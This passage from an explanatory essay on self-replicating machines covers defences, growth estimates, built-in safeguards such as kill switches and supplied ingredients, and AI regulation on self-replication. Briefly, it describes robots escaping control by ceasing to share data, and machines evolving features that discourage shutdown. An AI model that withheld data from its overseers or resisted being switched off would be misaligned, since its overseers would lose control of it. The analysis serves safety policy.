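Detecting a replicator is only useful if somebody can then stop it. Freitas proposes that factories build defensive robots in advance that don't replicate. He thinks they would have an advantage because destroying a machine is easier than building one. If a defender needs 10 seconds to find and disable a replicator that copies itself every 100 seconds, defenders with a tenth of the replicators' total mass can stop the replicators' numbers from growing.

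To stop airborne replicators, he suggests launching 88 kg of robots from each of a million sites. The robots would carry a fine net that covered the Earth and filtered the whole atmosphere in about a day. That is much longer than 3.5 hours, but once the sky was dark, the replicators would lack the light to keep multiplying exponentially, so the defending robots could catch up.

He imagines about 10^21 robots guarding against deliberate attacks that hide inside living things by visiting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year. They would inspect 10^19 cells a second. If even one inspection in a trillion gave a false alarm, there would be ten million false alarms a second, each requiring an immediate attack on something inside a living body.

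Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought such defences were worse than the risk. He warned in *Wired* that a protective shield might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body (Joy 2000). According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he later called the shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

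Freitas and Merkle answer that a ban on the whole technology would fail, and would mostly hold back the responsible people who might build defences. They quote Joy conceding in 2003 that "the good guys" needed a head start. Their argument answers Joy's call to give up the technology, but not his objection to the shield. Defenders that can't replicate are safer than ones that can, but 10^21 robots with permission to enter every cell could do a lot of harm without replicating. Finney also noticed that the defenders inspect every cell on the planet, yet the replicators they are hunting use energy less efficiently than grass.

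Freitas and Merkle expect a response like firefighting, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft, and predict that it will be "equally effective". But fire services have learned from many fires, most of them small. Nobody has practised stopping free-living machines, and if the first one spread quickly, there might be little chance to learn from it.

### A replicator that looks like industry

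Freitas's alarms wouldn't catch a network of automated mines and factories. Hotspots in satellite data would be factories, which already show up there. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, so industry would have to grow about 500-fold, or nine doublings, to release the 10^16 watts that go with 4°C of warming. At the fastest rates Binder calculated, this would take about nine years.

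Watching for losses of living matter wouldn't help much either. Freitas estimates that a replicator would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year to outpace regrowth. The lower figure is about 20 billion tonnes, and people already harvest roughly that much in crops, grazing and timber.

Everyone would know about the factories, but it would be hard to recognise that they had stopped serving anyone. The usual economic statistics could hide this, because gross domestic product counts new machines as well as consumer goods. If a country gave its people a smaller share of output and reinvested the rest, its economy would grow faster, and the government would probably take credit for the growth. A better warning sign would be a long fall in the share of output that reaches people, especially if nobody could say when it was supposed to recover.

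Even a clear warning might not bring a quick response. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol 13 years after scientists discovered that CFCs threaten ozone. In that time, an industry that doubled every year would grow about 8,000-fold.

### Safeguards inside the machine

A replicator that cannot work without its owner is safer than one that somebody has to find and stop. Shoch and Hupp needed a working network to stop their worm. But the broadcast architecture keeps the plans outside the machine, so a jammed network would halt the copying.

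This protection fails if the machine can store the instructions it receives. A designer might add memory for a good reason, such as keeping a lunar factory running when it loses contact with Earth. Anyone who obtained the plans and a transmitter could run the machines, so the Foresight Guidelines also recommend encrypting the instructions.

Making replicators depend on a supplied ingredient works in a similar way. The Guidelines, as reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, suggest a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. Biologists have built bacteria with this kind of dependence and measured how often they escape it.

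In 2015, groups led by George Church at Harvard and Farren Isaacs at Yale published results from *E. coli* with a rewritten genetic code. One three-letter "word" of the code no longer had a function, so the researchers made it stand for an artificial amino acid and inserted that word into genes the cell needs to live. Without the artificial amino acid, the cell can't complete the proteins and dies. The Yale group grew about 10^11 cells of its best strain and found no mutants that could grow without the amino acid. The Harvard group put the rate of such mutants in its best strains below about two in 10^12. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a rate below one in 10^8.

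These are excellent results, but industry uses far more cells than a laboratory can test. If one cell in 10^12 escapes, a population of 10^15 produces

10^15 × 10^−12 = 1,000 escapes

A dense culture has about 10^13 bacteria per litre, so 100 litres would hold 10^15. If one cell in 10^12 escaped, a 200-cubic-metre fermentation tank would produce about two million escapes. The true rate may be much lower, since neither group saw any escapes from its best strains. But a 99% chance of no escapes among 10^15 cells requires a rate of about one in 10^17, and checking that would require testing more than 10,000 litres of culture. Escaped cells must also survive outside the tank, and laboratory strains of *E. coli* survive poorly there.

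Larger machines are less likely to produce an escape because there are fewer of them. A million robots with an escape rate of one in 10^12 would have a one in a million chance of producing any escape. A robot that needs a supplied microchip is also very unlikely to acquire a chip factory by mutation. A person is more likely to find another source of chips for it.

In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues consider machines that are meant to evolve. In their scheme, two robots' digital plans are combined into a new plan, and a workshop builds the offspring from 3D-printed parts and ready-made batteries, motors and processors. They recommend a single reproduction centre, or very few. The centre could test each new robot, limit how many it built in a day and be shut down completely with a "kill switch".

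A daily limit on how many robots a centre can make turns exponential growth into steady growth. A centre that makes ten robots a day has made 3,650 after a year, whereas ten robots that doubled every month would number 40,960 by then, and their growth would keep accelerating. The limit works as long as the robots can't build another centre. As a precaution, Eiben and colleagues would also control the supply of an ingredient that the robots need.

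They think robots are more likely to escape control by ceasing to share their data, so they want each one to carry a recorder like an aeroplane's. They also worry that people will become fond of the robots. If big eyes or pleasant sounds made owners reluctant to switch a robot off, selection would favour those features even if nobody had asked for them. Something like this has already happened with software. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

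The Guidelines also suggest building in a date on which each machine stops, but evolution could remove this safeguard much more easily than it could supply an ability the machines lack. A mutant with a broken clock would go on copying itself after the others had stopped, and its descendants would take over.

### Rules proposed and adopted

People in the field drafted the Foresight Guidelines in 1999 and 2000. Besides the technical safeguards, the guidelines recommend records that would let an investigator trace any replicating system, and limits on who can obtain the means to build one. Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious".

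In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a study of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defences against them. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on experiments with "autonomous foraging replicators" made of nonbiological hardware. This is narrower than Phoenix and Drexler's later call to prohibit anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, and much narrower than the moratorium on all nanotechnology research that the campaign group ETC wanted (Hughes, 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*). Freitas excluded living organisms, which already had their own guidelines, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. His moratorium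 also wouldn't apply to an automated supply chain, since no single machine in it forages and copies itself.

Principle 22 of the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017, requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems "designed to" improve or replicate themselves rapidly. Read literally, this doesn't cover a system that replicates without anyone having designed it to. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a stricter rule, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Both are voluntary.

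The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on self-replication. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, lists models making copies of themselves among these risks. The wording covers both accidental and deliberate copying.

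The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of pieces of text in the training data. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text, that gives

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24

or about a quarter of the threshold. Anthropic's warning about self-replication on household devices concerned models of this size or smaller. The Commission can apply the duties to a smaller model, but it has to single that model out first.

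A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Its training-compute threshold is ten times that of the EU's AI Act. Neither law covers a group of automated firms that replicates as a whole.

### Who pays for the safeguards

Safeguards cost money, and a firm that uses them may fall behind one that doesn't. The bacteria that Rugbjerg and colleagues modified to keep making mevalonic acid, for example, grew more slowly or made less of it. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. The argument is against a total ban, but a firm's lawyers could also use it against an expensive safeguard. The makers of leaded petrol defended their product for decades,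 and an equally profitable replicator would have defenders too.

Owners have some reason to prevent runaway replication, but often not enough. Runaway machines use up feedstock, damage the owner's property and may compete with the products the owner sells. The owner may also have to pay for damage to others. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a runaway from 1% to 0.1%. If a runaway would cost the owner $50 million, the safeguard saves the owner an average of $450,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying for the owner alone. If a runaway would also cost everyone else $5 billion, the safeguard saves them an average of $45 million a year.

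The law could make the owner pay for everybody's losses, but a firm with $50 million can't pay $5 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would charge more for an unsafe design. The Foresight Guidelines suggest insurance discounts for developers that comply.

Sometimes the owner wants the safeguard for commercial reasons. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company, Delta and Pine Land, received a patent on a way to make crops whose seeds wouldn't sprout. Such a crop can't spread by seed, and farmers have to buy new seed every year. The strongest opposition came on behalf of farmers who save their seed. ETC, then working under another name, campaigned against the method and called it "Terminator" technology. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds.

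The owners' interest in preventing runaway copies gives much less protection against aggregate replication. A firm that sells mining robots to an automated steelworks gains sales when the steelworks expands and orders more, so it would have no reason to pay for a safeguard that reduced them.
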